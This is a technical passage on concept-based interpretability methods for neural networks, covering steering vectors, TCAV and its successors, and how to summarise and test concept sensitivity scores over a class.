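The analyst can scale the steps by how far apart the concept and reference examples are along v on average, or by how much a·v varies among ordinary inputs. Adding a multiple of a concept vector while the network runs is called steering. To audit language models with steering, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) first remove the activation's component along the vector, then add steps scaled to the range of the concept that the model itself expresses (*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*).

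Even a step of reasonable length can produce an activation that no real input would. For example, if the worked network's chosen layer ends in a ReLU, its values can't be negative, but a step of 2 along v moves the activation from (1, 2) to (−0.2, 3.6).

Other violations are harder to spot. In the distractor example, a₁ = s + d and a₂ = d, where s is the strength of the stripes and d is the background brightness. Suppose s can only lie between 0 and 1. A fully striped image with d = 3 has the activation (4, 3). A step of 1 along the correct concept direction, (1, 0), gives (5, 3), an impossible combination because it would require s = 2. Checking each value against its usual range would miss the problem, because 5 and 3 are both ordinary values for this layer. For example, an unstriped image with d = 5 has the activation (5, 5).

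In a real layer, thousands of values depend on one another in ways the analyst doesn't know. One rough check is to compare the distance from the moved activation to its nearest real neighbours with the usual distances between real activations. This can catch a step that is far too long, but probably not a subtler mismatch. The output after an unrealistic step still shows how the head responds to that activation, but it may be poor evidence of what would happen if the image had more stripes.

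If the analyst has pairs of images that differ only in the concept, they can avoid the problem by running both images in a pair through the network and comparing the actual change in the output with S times the distance moved along v. This tests both straight-line approximations at once. If the results don't match, the analyst can compare the actual movement of the activation with v to find out which approximation failed.

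### Replacing the derivative with a finite step

If the head bends, one remedy is to measure the change over a finite step directly. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, do this with a method they call Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV). They score each input by

p(a + αv) − p(a)

where p is the class probability that the head computes from an activation and α is the step length, which they set to 10. RCAV no longer assumes that the head is straight, but it still uses one direction v for every input. The vector comes from a logistic regression that separates one concept from the others, fitted to 100–300 examples per concept.

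Pfau and colleagues tested how well the scores predict real effects by altering the input images and recording how the network's predictions changed. Their first test used microscope images of lymph nodes. They increased the contrast of the cancerous tissue in the training images, so that the network could learn to treat high contrast as a sign of cancer, then changed the contrast of each test image by 3%. The second test used pictures of clothes with artificial textures. In training, all T-shirts had spirals and all other shirts had zigzags. The researchers then blended the textures, for example by shifting a T-shirt's texture 10% of the way from spirals to zigzags.

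They measured how often each method correctly ranked two images by how strongly the alteration affected the network's prediction for each. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Test | RCAV | TCAV's derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue contrast, early layer | 92% | 45% |
| Tissue contrast, three later layers | 83–91% | 68–70% |
| Clothing textures | 64% | 53% |

Pfau and colleagues take the derivative's poor result as a sign that the straight-line approximation fails even for small changes, but their test of different step lengths makes this doubtful. In the early layer, a step of 0.1 still ordered 81% of the pairs correctly, compared with 94% for a step of 10. The average change in probability grew in proportion to the step, as it would on a straight line, from 0.00002 at 0.1 to 0.0002 at 1 and 0.002 at 10. However, an average could hide curves that bend in opposite directions for different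 images.

A step that short gives nearly the same ranking as the derivative of the probability, so curvature alone can't explain why TCAV did no better than guessing. It may matter more that TCAV's score, which Pfau and colleagues describe as the cosine similarity between the concept vector and the gradient, ignores the gradient's length. When the network is almost certain, the gradient of the probability can be tiny while its angle to v stays the same, so the angle alone can't rank images by how much their predictions change. The comparison therefore supports measuring the size of the change in probability more strongly than it supports taking a long step.

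On the clothes, relying on a single direction seems to have been the main limit on performance. Pfau and colleagues measured how each image's activation changed when they altered the concept, then estimated how well one direction could account for all these changes. The estimates were 24–44% for textures, depending on the layer, and 37–84% for contrast. For textures, RCAV gave useful scores for individual images in only two layers. But the estimate is a rough guide to performance. In the tissue images, the layer with the lowest estimate, 37%, ordered 89% of pairs correctly, while a layer with an estimate of 80% ordered 83% correctly.

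In practice the true effects are unknown, so an analyst can't tune the step length to match them. Pfau and colleagues suggest a step that changes the probability by 0.001 to 0.1. This keeps the effect within the range observed in their tests, but it doesn't ensure that the moved activation resembles a real one. A step of 100 also ordered 91% of the pairs correctly, so good rankings don't require realistic activations.

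### Sensitivity and contribution

A concept can be responsible for much of a prediction and still have a sensitivity near zero. Suppose the zebra logit rises as stripes appear, then levels off once the animal is clearly striped. Adding more stripes to a photo of a zebra would have almost no effect, but removing the existing ones might change the prediction completely. Sensitivity measures the effect of a small further change, while a concept's contribution is how much of the output comes from its current level, compared with some starting point.

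Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds* that a high sensitivity doesn't show how much the concept matters to the prediction. Moving along the concept vector might raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92.

In the worked network, a step of 1 along v moves the activation from (1, 2) to (0.4, 2.8) and raises the logit by 2.2. But the sensitivity at (0.4, 2.8) is only 0.2.

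Adding up the slopes along the way recovers this amount. For a starting activation a′ and a final activation a,

h(a) − h(a′) = ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + τ(a − a′)) · (a − a′) dτ

where τ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In the example, the slope is 4.2 for the first half of the path and 0.2 for the second half, and the average is 2.2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this technique in 2017, under the name integrated gradients, to measure the contributions of individual input values such as pixels.

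Schrouff and colleagues apply it to concepts. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity is

C(x) = (a − a′)·v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + τ(a − a′)) · v dτ

The first factor is how far the activation lies from the starting point in the concept's direction, and the second is the average sensitivity along the path. The first factor can be negative, so a concept can have a positive sensitivity and a negative contribution. For example, if stripes raise the zebra logit and a horse is less striped than the starting point, the lack of stripes lowers the logit.

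### Choosing the starting point

The contribution depends heavily on where the path starts. The table shows three starting points for the final activation (0.4, 2.8).

| Start | Distance along v | Average sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The third starting point has the same reading a·v as the final activation, so the concept contributes nothing to the change in the logit between them. From (0, 0), the logit rises by 5.2 in total, of which 4.4 comes from movement along v and 0.8 from movement at right angles to it. If the second part were negative, the concept's contribution would exceed the total change. For the same reason, the contributions of several overlapping concepts may not add up to the total.

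Schrouff and colleagues tried several kinds of starting point. One option is the activation of an uninformative input, such as a black image or one for which the network's prediction is neutral. A zebra photo differs from a black image in far more than its stripes, so many other features also change along the path. The average sensitivity can then reflect how the head behaves on dark or half-formed images.

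Another option is to remove some of the concept from the activation itself, so that a′ = a − λv for some positive λ. The path then runs along v, and the integral reduces to h(a) − h(a′). This is the same kind of calculation as RCAV's, but with a backward step. The analyst can choose λ so that a′ lies on the boundary of the linear classifier that defined the concept. Removing the concept seems the most direct way to measure how much the stripes in a photo contribute, although it can also produce an activation that matches no real image. Schrouff and colleagues expect the best starting point to vary with the application.

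One test of the integrated method used images of bars that were either red or green and either horizontal or vertical. A network trained to recognise orientation was 100% accurate on new images, and colour was unrelated to the answer. TCAV still found a significant effect of colour in two of the three layers, whereas the integrated method did not. Part of the improvement may come from how the sensitivities were combined across images. The TCAV score counts only their signs, while the integrated method averages their values, and the sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation. Averaging the ordinary sensitivities might also have reduced the false effect of colour.

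*Visual-TCAV* (2024) also computes how much a concept contributed to a chosen class for each image, using what Wenkmann and Garreau describe as an integrated-gradients approach. It starts from a difference-of-means vector and combines the grid positions to give one weight per channel. Averaging the contributions over many images gives a result for the whole class. The method also maps where the network recognised the concept in each image, which partly restores the location information that a single sensitivity lacks.

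### Concept Gradient

Longer steps and path integrals deal with a curved head, but they still assume that one direction represents the concept. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, drop this assumption by replacing the linear classifier with a second neural network. This network computes c(a), the amount of the concept in an activation, and its gradient ∇c(a) can point in a different direction for each input. The concept gradient is

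CG(x) = ∇c(a) · ∇h(a) / ‖∇c(a)‖²

The formula comes from finding the shortest movement that raises c by one unit. To first order, this movement is ∇c(a)/‖∇c(a)‖², and its dot product with ∇h(a) is the resulting change in the output.

The earlier square of four animals shows why a changing direction can help. Tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). The striped and unstriped animals both have a mean activation of (0, 0), so the difference of means gives no direction. The curved function c(a) = a₁a₂ separates the two groups, with a value of 1 for striped animals and −1 for the others. Its gradient is (a₂, a₁), which points in opposite directions for tigers and zebras. If the zebra logit is −a₁ − a₂, the concept gradient is +1 for the zebra and −1 for the tiger, so making the tiger more striped in this layer moves it further from the zebras.

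When c is linear, with weights w, the concept gradient equals the ordinary sensitivity divided by ‖w‖. It has the same sign as in TCAV, but it gives the change in output per unit of the concept instead of per unit of distance in activation space. Bai and colleagues give an example in which the output is 0.1c₀ + c₁, so c₁ has ten times the effect of c₀. If a hidden layer stores c₀ at 1/100 of its original scale, the ordinary sensitivities to c₀ and c₁ are 10 and 1, which reverses their order. The concept gradients are 0.1 and 1, the same as the coefficients in the output.

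However, c is trained to detect the concept, so its gradient has the same weakness as a classifier vector, and the concept gradient can have the wrong sign even when c is perfect. In the distractor example, c(a) = a₁ − a₂ recovers the stripes exactly. With the head h = a₁ + 2a₂, the concept gradient is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5, although adding one unit of stripes raises the logit by 1. Bai and colleagues prove that many movements raise c by the same amount and differ only in parts that leave c unchanged. They choose the shortest to leave out changes unrelated to the concept. Here the shortest movement is (0.5, −0.5), which adds one unit of stripes but also removes half a unit of the distractor. The correct movement, (1, 0), is longer, so their method does not choose it.

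Their method can also take several concepts together and measure the effect of each with the others held fixed. If the output is x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁, the concept gradients are 1 and about 1.1 when each concept is treated separately, but −9 and 10 when they are treated together, because the output equals −9c₀ + 10c₁. As with the overlapping vectors in the previous section, both pairs are correct but measure different things.

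In a synthetic test with two curved concepts and known effects, the concept gradient's mean squared error was about a tenth of the best linear vector's. Some of the gap may come from a mismatch in units, since the researchers compared sensitivities per unit of distance with true effects per unit of concept.

The larger test used photos of 200 bird species and 112 attributes, such as bill shape and eye colour. For each photo, Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by their concept gradients and measured what share of the attributes labelled as present appeared in the top 30. This share was about 98% for each of three networks, compared with 61% to 73% for TCAV's best layers. Treating all the concepts together reduced it from 98% to 31% in one network. Different ways of scaling the gradient made almost no difference.

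These figures measure whether the highest-ranked concepts are present in the photo, not whether they affect the output. A plainly visible attribute may have no effect on the output, and an attribute that the network does use may have a small slope because the logit has levelled off. The labels also came from a majority vote within each species, so every photo of a species had the same attributes. A concept model could therefore score well by recognising the species, and its gradient would then resemble that of the species' logit whether or not the network used the attribute.

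The concept model also has to resemble the network it explains. Bai and colleagues make it by copying the original network and retraining its later layers to predict the concepts. They retrain progressively more layers until the accuracy stops improving, and the rankings also tended to be best at that point. Gradients computed at the input identified 87–95% of the attributes with two concept models of the same design as the original network, but only 49–62% with two of different designs. Starting the concept model from general-purpose weights instead of the original network's weights lowered the share of attributes identified from 87% to 58%, though the model still predicted the concepts with 92% accuracy.

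The method needs more labelled examples than fitting one vector does to avoid overfitting, and it requires time to train another network. It also still measures a derivative, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the effect of a larger change requires an intervention.

### Concept Activation Regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar also let the direction vary, but they work from the positions of the examples instead of training a second network. Their measure of similarity between two activations is usually

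κ(a, b) = exp(−γ²‖a − b‖²)

which is 1 when the activations are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ controls how quickly it falls. The concept density at an activation is then

ρ(a) = average of κ(a, aᶜ) − average of κ(a, aʳ)

where aᶜ runs over the concept examples and aʳ over an equal number of reference examples. It is positive where concept examples are more concentrated nearby and negative where reference examples are. A support vector machine that uses the same κ divides the space into a region with the concept and a region without it. The concept region can consist of separate clusters, such as one for tigers and one for zebras.

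The gradient ∇ρ(a) serves as a local concept vector, and the sensitivity becomes

S(x) = ∇ρ(a) · ∇h(a)

If κ(a, b) is the dot product a·b, then ∇ρ equals the difference of means everywhere. With the exponential κ and a small γ, all the examples count about equally, and ∇ρ again points roughly along the difference of means. With a large γ, only the closest examples matter. In the distractor example, where the striped and unstriped activations form two parallel lines, a large γ would make ∇ρ between the lines point along (1, −1), the direction of the classifier vector that gave the wrong sign. The choice of γ can therefore change the sign of the sensitivity.

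Most of Crabbé and van der Schaar's main results concern a different score, TCAR, which is the share of a class's inputs whose activations fall inside the concept region. They compared it with the share of the class's inputs that people had labelled as showing the concept, using networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds.

| Correlation with human labels | TCAR | TCAV score |
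|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

"Concept Activation Regions" concludes that TCAR describes the relation between classes and concepts more faithfully than TCAV. TCAR does estimate better how often the concept occurs. But it never uses the output's gradient, so it can't distinguish a concept the network uses from one it merely encodes. If every photo of a bird species shows a tree branch, the TCAR score for "branch" could be 1 even if branches have no effect on the prediction. The TCAV score would be useful in that case because it doesn't have to match how often branches occur.

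The regions recognised concepts in new examples more accurately than linear classifiers, especially in the last layers. For the bird attributes, average accuracy was 93% in the layer before the output. Good accuracy required about 200 concept examples and 200 reference examples, and adding more made little difference.

The exponential κ also shrinks so quickly with distance that an activation far from every example has a density and gradient close to zero, which makes the sensitivity near zero whatever the head computes. Crabbé and van der Schaar had this problem when they used the density to find which pixels mattered to a concept. Their first version kept only the examples that fixed the region's boundary, and the scores often vanished. They then used all the examples, which takes longer, and limited each set to 250. They also searched over 1,000 settings to choose γ. The length of ∇ρ still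 varies between inputs, so an analyst comparing the size of the sensitivity across inputs should scale ∇ρ to length one, and treat the result with caution where the original gradient was close to zero.

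## Summarising sensitivities over a class

A sensitivity describes one photo, but people usually ask about a class, such as whether stripes matter for zebras. The TCAV score is the usual way to summarise sensitivities over a class. It is simple to compute, but it can reach its maximum when the effect is tiny, and it can change between runs even when the concept vector barely changes.

### Counting signs

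For a class with m inputs,

TCAV score = (number of inputs with S(x) > 0) / m

Kim and colleagues include every input with the class label, so zebras that the network misclassifies count too. They point out that the score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, and that a different measure could take their sizes into account. The obvious alternative is the mean sensitivity. The table compares the score with the mean for four made-up concepts and 100 zebra photos.

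| Sensitivities of the 100 photos | TCAV score | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All +0.001 | 1.0 | +0.001 |
| 90 at +0.02, 10 at −3 | 0.9 | −0.28 |
| 50 at +2, 50 at −2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All exactly 0 | 0 | 0 |

The concept in the first row gets a perfect score although it hardly affects the logit. In the second row, the score indicates a positive effect but the mean is negative, because ten photos with strongly negative sensitivities outweigh ninety with slightly positive ones. The third concept has a large effect on every photo, but the positive and negative effects cancel out in both summaries. The concept in the last row affects nothing, but it gets the same score as one that lowers the logit of every photo, because the inequality in the definition is strict. A histogram of the sensitivities would distinguish all four cases.

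Because the score ignores the size of each sensitivity, rescaling the concept vector or all the activations doesn't change it, and a few extreme gradients can't dominate it. The mean lacks these advantages, but it equals the dot product of v with the average gradient, so it changes smoothly as v changes, whereas the score jumps each time an input's sensitivity crosses zero.

Both summaries also depend on which photos of the class the analyst has. If 80% of all zebra photos had a positive sensitivity, the score from a random sample of 50 would typically be off by about 0.06, even with a perfect concept vector.

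### When the head is linear

If the head is linear, h(a) = w·a + b, its gradient is w at every activation. All inputs then have the same sensitivity, w·v, and the TCAV score is 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise. *E-TCAV*, a preprint from May 2026, states this as a theorem. The result holds for any vector v, including one fitted to random photos. A score of 1.0 over a thousand zebra photos therefore shows only that w·v is positive, which a single photo would also show.

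Linear heads are common. ResNet, Inception and DenseNet networks average each channel over the image and then compute the logits with a single layer of weights, so the head is linear from the averaged activations onwards. Because averaging is also linear, the head in ResNet and Inception is linear from the output of the last convolutional block.

*E-TCAV* reports scores that show this effect for the concept "necktie" in a network that distinguishes blond from non-blond hair. With SVM vectors from 30 runs, the scores at the last block of Inception had a mean of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, exactly what 16 ones and 14 zeros would produce. The mean therefore shows that w·v was positive in about half of the runs, not that neckties affected about half of the photos.

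A linear head may also explain why every kind of vector got a perfect result in ResNet18 in one of the FunnyBirds tests. The measure was the score's distance from 0.5, which is always largest when the score can only be 0 or 1.

### The last hidden layer as a shortcut

*E-TCAV* proposes using this property to save time. The analyst fits a difference-of-means vector in the last hidden layer and uses the sign of w·v as the score for any of the last few layers. This requires no gradients and no photos of the class. It reduced running time by 13% to 32% on a data set of faces. The saving is probably modest because the analyst still has to run the concept and reference examples through the network.

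The shortcut works only if the earlier layers would have given the same score. To test this, the preprint defines the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, averaged over concepts. The test covers 28 concepts and 50 class-concept pairs, on faces, skin lesions, synthetic shapes, ImageNet photos and Wikipedia comments. Agreement was mostly above 0.75. The table shows the results for ResNet50 with difference-of-means vectors.

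| Blocks before the last hidden layer | Faces | Skin lesions | Shapes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.24 |

The agreement in the first row is weak evidence because it follows from algebra. The only operation between the two layers is averaging, so the difference of means after averaging equals the average of the difference of means before it. If we use the same examples for both layers, w·v must have the same sign in both.

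An agreement of 0.75 is also less impressive than it sounds, because guessing a score of 0.5 for every concept, without running the network, always gives an agreement of at least 0.5. The shortcut's agreement fell below 0.5 in the last two rows for ImageNet, which cover the familiar test of stripes in zebras, tigers, lions and leopards.

Agreement doesn't always decline steadily with distance. For the faces in DenseNet, it was 0.20 for the nearest layer tested and 1.00 for the furthest. SVM vectors agreed better on ImageNet, from 0.95 down to 0.44, and the preprint recommends them there, although vectors can agree and still give the wrong answer.

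It helps to work out what the shortcut measures. Let μ_c and μ_r be the mean activations of the concept and reference examples in the last hidden layer. Because the head is linear,

w·(μ_c − μ_r) = average logit of the concept examples − average logit of the reference examples

The shortcut therefore gives "striped" a score of 1 for "zebra" exactly when the striped photos have a higher average zebra logit than the reference photos. An analyst could check this without a concept vector by running both sets through the network and comparing the average logits. The comparison is useful, but it includes the effect of every other difference between the two sets, and it can't show whether stripes matter more for some zebra photos than for others. Reporting the difference in average logits is also better than reducing it to 0 or 1, because a score of 1 treats a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 5.

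### Testing the score against 0.5

Any set of images yields a vector and any vector yields a score, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test. The analyst keeps the concept examples and draws a new random set of reference examples for each run, typically 500 times. Each run produces a new vector and a new TCAV score. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the mean score differs from 0.5:

t = (mean score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

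A meaningful concept should give consistent scores whichever reference photos are drawn. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for "zebra" with some vectors, but the test rejected it. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

An effect can pass the significance test and still be small. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. With 500 runs, a mean score of 0.53 gives t = 3.4, which is highly significant. With 30 runs, the number that *E-TCAV* uses, the same mean gives t = 0.8, which is not significant. The analyst chooses the number of runs, so almost any consistent departure from 0.5 can become significant with enough runs.

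Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, m, to limit the chance of any false positive. They use m = 2, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. An analyst who screens ten concepts in eight layers runs 80 tests, and about two of them would pass at 0.025 by chance. The corrected threshold for all 80 tests would be 0.05/80, or about 0.0006.

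### Random photos can pass the test

A more basic weakness of the test is that only the reference examples change between runs. Suppose an analyst picks 50 photos at random, labels them "concept A" and keeps them for every run. The photos have nothing in common, but their mean activation still differs by chance from the mean of all photos, and that difference is part of the vector in every run.

With difference-of-means vectors, the resulting consistency is easy to estimate. The accidental offset of the 50 fixed photos has a squared length proportional to 1/50. If each run uses 500 new reference photos, their offset has a squared length proportional to 1/500. In a layer with many dimensions, the offsets are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the cosine similarity between the vectors from two runs is about

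(1/50) / (1/50 + 1/500) = 0.91

Similar vectors usually give similar scores. If "concept A" scores about 0.7 in run after run, the t-test result will be significant. Using more reference photos makes this worse, because the vectors become more alike while the concept remains meaningless. The test can detect a result that depends on the choice of reference photos, but it can't show whether the concept photos have anything in common.

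A better test compares the concept with many meaningless ones:

1. draw, say, 99 random sets of photos, each as large as the concept set;
2. treat each set as a concept, with the same layer, class, reference examples and number of runs;
3. record one average score per set;
4. count how many of these scores are at least as far from 0.5 as the real concept's score.

If two of the 99 random scores are at least as extreme as the concept's score, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. Each random set contributes one score, however many runs went into it. Treating 500 runs of a single random set as 500 random concepts would bring back the original weakness.

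The choice of random sets determines what the test can rule out. The close-ups of striped fabric described earlier may pass the test against random photos of streets and animals just because they are close-ups. Random sets of assorted fabric photos would make the comparison fairer. Even then, the test can't distinguish stripes from something else that appears in every concept photo.

With a linear head, about half of the random sets in this comparison will have a TCAV score of 1 and the other half 0, so the score can't distinguish a concept from a random set. The analyst has to compare the values of w·v instead.

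### Why the score can stay unstable

In a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Wenkmann and Garreau analysed what happens when the concept examples stay fixed and the number of random reference examples, N, grows. Their main theorem covers vectors from logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. If w_N is the fitted weight vector and w_∞ is the vector it approaches, then √N(w_N − w_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance. The theorem has four conditions:

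- the reference activations surround the mean of the concept activations, with some lying beyond it in every direction;
- the classifier's offset b falls as the reference examples come to outnumber the concept examples, so that N·eᵇ approaches a finite constant;
- the fitted weights approach a fixed vector;
- extreme reference activations are rare enough, as they are when activations are bounded or normally distributed.

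The third condition assumes that the vector converges, and the theorem adds the rate of convergence. Under a further technical condition, this rate gives the 1/N decline in variance mentioned earlier, both for the vector and for the sensitivity of any one input, which is a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

The TCAV score doesn't always stabilise as reference examples are added, because it depends on the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose a photo's sensitivity would be μ with unlimited reference examples, and the estimate from N examples varies around μ with standard deviation σ/√N. The estimate then has the wrong sign with probability of about Φ(−√N|μ|/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When μ is 0.05σ, reducing this probability to 5% takes about 1,100 examples. When μ is exactly zero, the estimate is equally likely to be positive or negative,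 however many examples there are. Averaging over many photos doesn't remove the problem, because all the photos in a class share the same concept vector and their signs tend to flip together.

Wenkmann and Garreau call these inputs borderline points and argue that they can stop the score's variance from falling. They base this part on intuition and experiments. If an input's sensitivity is only close to zero, its sign eventually settles, so the variance can stop falling permanently only if some inputs have gradients exactly perpendicular to the limiting vector, which should be unusual in a trained network.

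They tested four types of data:

- images, with the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet50 and other classifiers;
- tables, with "male" and "female" as concepts in a small network that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000;
- text, with positive, negative and neutral adjectives as concepts in language models that process film reviews;
- images combined with text, where the output was the similarity between a zebra photo and the words "a photo of a zebra".

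For each N between 10 and 300, they fitted 50 vectors and measured the variance, repeating this ten times. They then fitted A/N + B curves to many of the results, where B estimates the variance that would remain with unlimited reference examples. The table gives B for one layer of ResNet50 and one layer of BERT.

| Network | Vector | B for the vector | B for the TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Difference of means | 0.011 | 0.0003 |
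| ResNet50 | Logistic regression | 0.100 | 0.0013 |
| ResNet50 | SVM | 0.488 | 0.0031 |
| BERT | Difference of means | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| BERT | Logistic regression | 0.096 | 0.023 |
| BERT | SVM | 0.298 | 0.037 |

The floor for the score is negligible in some cases and substantial in others. A variance of 0.0003 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.02, while a variance of 0.037 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.19, enough to move a score from 0.7 to 0.5. Within each network, the score's floor is highest where the vector's own floor is highest, so borderline inputs are probably only part of the explanation. The SVM vectors in particular were still changing at N = 300, so their scores could not be stable either.

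For a stable vector to steer a network or correct a bias, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using the difference of means, with as many reference examples as possible in a single run. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the reference examples among several runs and averaging the scores. In their image test, they divided 2,000 random photos among different numbers of runs, and the variance of the average score fell as the number of runs rose. Larger sets of concept examples gave steadier vectors and sensitivities, but the scores improved less predictably.

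### A smooth score

In a May 2026 preprint, Schnoor and colleagues address the instability by removing the jump at zero. Their score, α-TCAV, replaces the count of positive sensitivities with the average of Φ(αS(x)). A sensitivity near zero then contributes about 0.5, a large positive one nearly 1 and a large negative one nearly 0. Increasing the constant α makes this change steeper, and the result approaches the ordinary TCAV score. As α shrinks, every input's contribution approaches 0.5.

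The right steepness depends on how uncertain each sensitivity is, and this varies between inputs because their gradients differ. Schnoor and colleagues therefore divide each sensitivity by its standard error, τ. For a difference-of-means vector, the calculation is

τ² = var_c(∇h·a) / n_c + var_r(∇h·a) / n_r

Here n_c and n_r are the numbers of concept and reference examples, var_c and var_r are the variances within each group, and ∇h is the gradient at the input under study. The analyst takes the dot product of this gradient with each example's activation. The difference between the two groups' average dot products is the sensitivity before v is scaled to length one. S/τ is the t-statistic used to compare two groups in an ordinary experiment, and rescaling v does not change it.

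The class score is the average of Φ(κS/τ), and Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ.

With κ = 1, the score is calibrated. If positive and negative effects of every size were equally plausible beforehand, Φ(S/τ) is the probability that the input's true sensitivity is positive, given the examples. The class score is the average of these probabilities, so a calibrated score of 0.76 doesn't mean that 76% of the photos have a positive sensitivity. It doesn't measure the size of the effect either, because with enough examples even a tiny positive effect gives a score near 1.

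With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same expected value as the average of s ordinary TCAV scores, each from a separate part of the sample. Its variance is no larger, and for an input with a true sensitivity of zero it is about a third smaller. Schnoor and colleagues prove that this smooth score equals the average of the s scores, averaged again over all the sets of batch vectors that could have produced the same combined vector, so it does not depend on how the sample is split. The proof assumes normally distributed vectors and a known covariance, which the analyst has to estimate in practice.

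The standard error τ also treats the concept examples as a random sample, whereas the test of Kim and colleagues treats them as fixed. This makes the calibrated score less likely to be misleading when the concept is meaningless. For a concept defined by 50 random photos, S/τ is usually between −2 and 2, and Φ(S/τ) for a single input is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a linear head, S/τ is the same for every input, so a random concept has a 5% chance of a calibrated class score above 0.95 and a 50% chance of an ordinary TCAV score of 1.

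### One sample or several

Suppose an input's true sensitivity is small and positive, with μ/σ = 0.05, and the analyst has 400 examples. A single vector from all 400 gives a positive sensitivity with probability Φ(√400 × 0.05) = Φ(1) = 0.84. If the analyst divides the examples into four batches of 100, each batch's vector gives a positive sensitivity with probability Φ(√100 × 0.05) = Φ(0.5) = 0.69. The table shows this input's score under four methods. The last column gives the score's average squared distance from 1, the correct score for a positive sensitivity.

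| Method | Mean | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector, ordinary count | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Four vectors, average of the counts | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| One vector, smooth score matched to four batches | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| One vector, calibrated smooth score | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Splitting the sample cuts the variance from 0.13 to 0.05, but it also pulls the mean towards 0.5, because each of the four vectors is noisier. The calibrated score is about as stable as the average of four counts and closer to the right answer. The ordinary count can be more accurate when the evidence is strong enough to justify an unqualified yes. If μ/σ were 0.15, for example, its mean squared error would be about 0.001, compared with 0.003 for the calibrated score.

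Wenkmann and Garreau, who want the reported score to vary as little as possible when someone repeats the analysis, recommend splitting the sample. Schnoor and colleagues, who also care about how far the score is from the truth, recommend keeping it whole. Low variance alone is not enough reason to choose a method, because one that always returned 0.5 would have no variance. Neither group favours a single ordinary count when the sensitivities are close to zero.

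If the sample is fixed, there is a stronger case for keeping it whole than for splitting it, provided the analyst uses a smooth score or reports the sensitivities directly. Splitting is still reasonable for an analyst who wants the ordinary TCAV score from standard software. If the concept examples are fixed but reference examples are unlimited, the analyst doesn't have to choose, because adding runs doesn't make any of them smaller.

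The shift towards 0.5 can also make published results hard to compare. Two teams could study the same network and concept, average over the same number of runs, and report 0.69 and 0.84 only because one used more examples per run.

### Results on birds

Schnoor and colleagues tested their scores on CUB, a collection of photos of 200 bird species with labelled attributes. They took a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, kept its layers fixed and trained a nonlinear head on top so that the gradients would not all be identical. They studied ten attributes and ten species with samples of 40, 160 and 400 examples, and drew each sample 250 times. The multi-run procedure used five batches.

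The ordinary TCAV score varied the most between samples. The smooth score that matches the mean of several runs varied the least and came about as close to the reference values as the average of five runs did. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of concepts, so its main benefit was a better indication of uncertainty.

The true sensitivities were unknown, so Schnoor and colleagues used the signs given by a vector from a larger set of examples as the reference. They built this vector in two ways. In the first, they compared all the photos with an attribute to all those without it. In the second, they made this comparison within each species and then averaged over species, so that a vector for an attribute such as a red wing would be less likely to represent the species that have red wings.

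The calibrated score predicted the signs best when the reference was the pooled vector, but the more conservative matched score was generally more reliable when the reference was the vector balanced by species. The share of a species' photos with a positive sensitivity often differed considerably between the two reference vectors. For some of the smoothed scores, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly as the samples grew, because less noise made the difference between the two directions more visible. A calibrated score accounts for having few examples, but it can still indicate high confidence in the wrong sign when the examples define the wrong direction.

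### What to report

A TCAV score on its own leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A fuller report for each class and layer would include:

- the number and source of the concept, reference and class examples, and the number of examples per run;
- whether the head is linear from the chosen layer onwards, in which case the size of w·v should replace the score;
- a histogram of the sensitivities, or at least their mean and spread alongside the share that are positive;
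- how much the results change when both the concept and the reference examples are redrawn;
- the scores of random concepts that went through the same procedure;
- the number of concepts, layers and classes tested, including those without a significant result.

The analyst can redraw the examples without making each run smaller by using the bootstrap, which samples the existing examples with replacement until each new set is as large as the original. This shows how much the result depends on the particular examples in the collection, but not how it would change with a collection from another source.

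## Tests where the true effect is known

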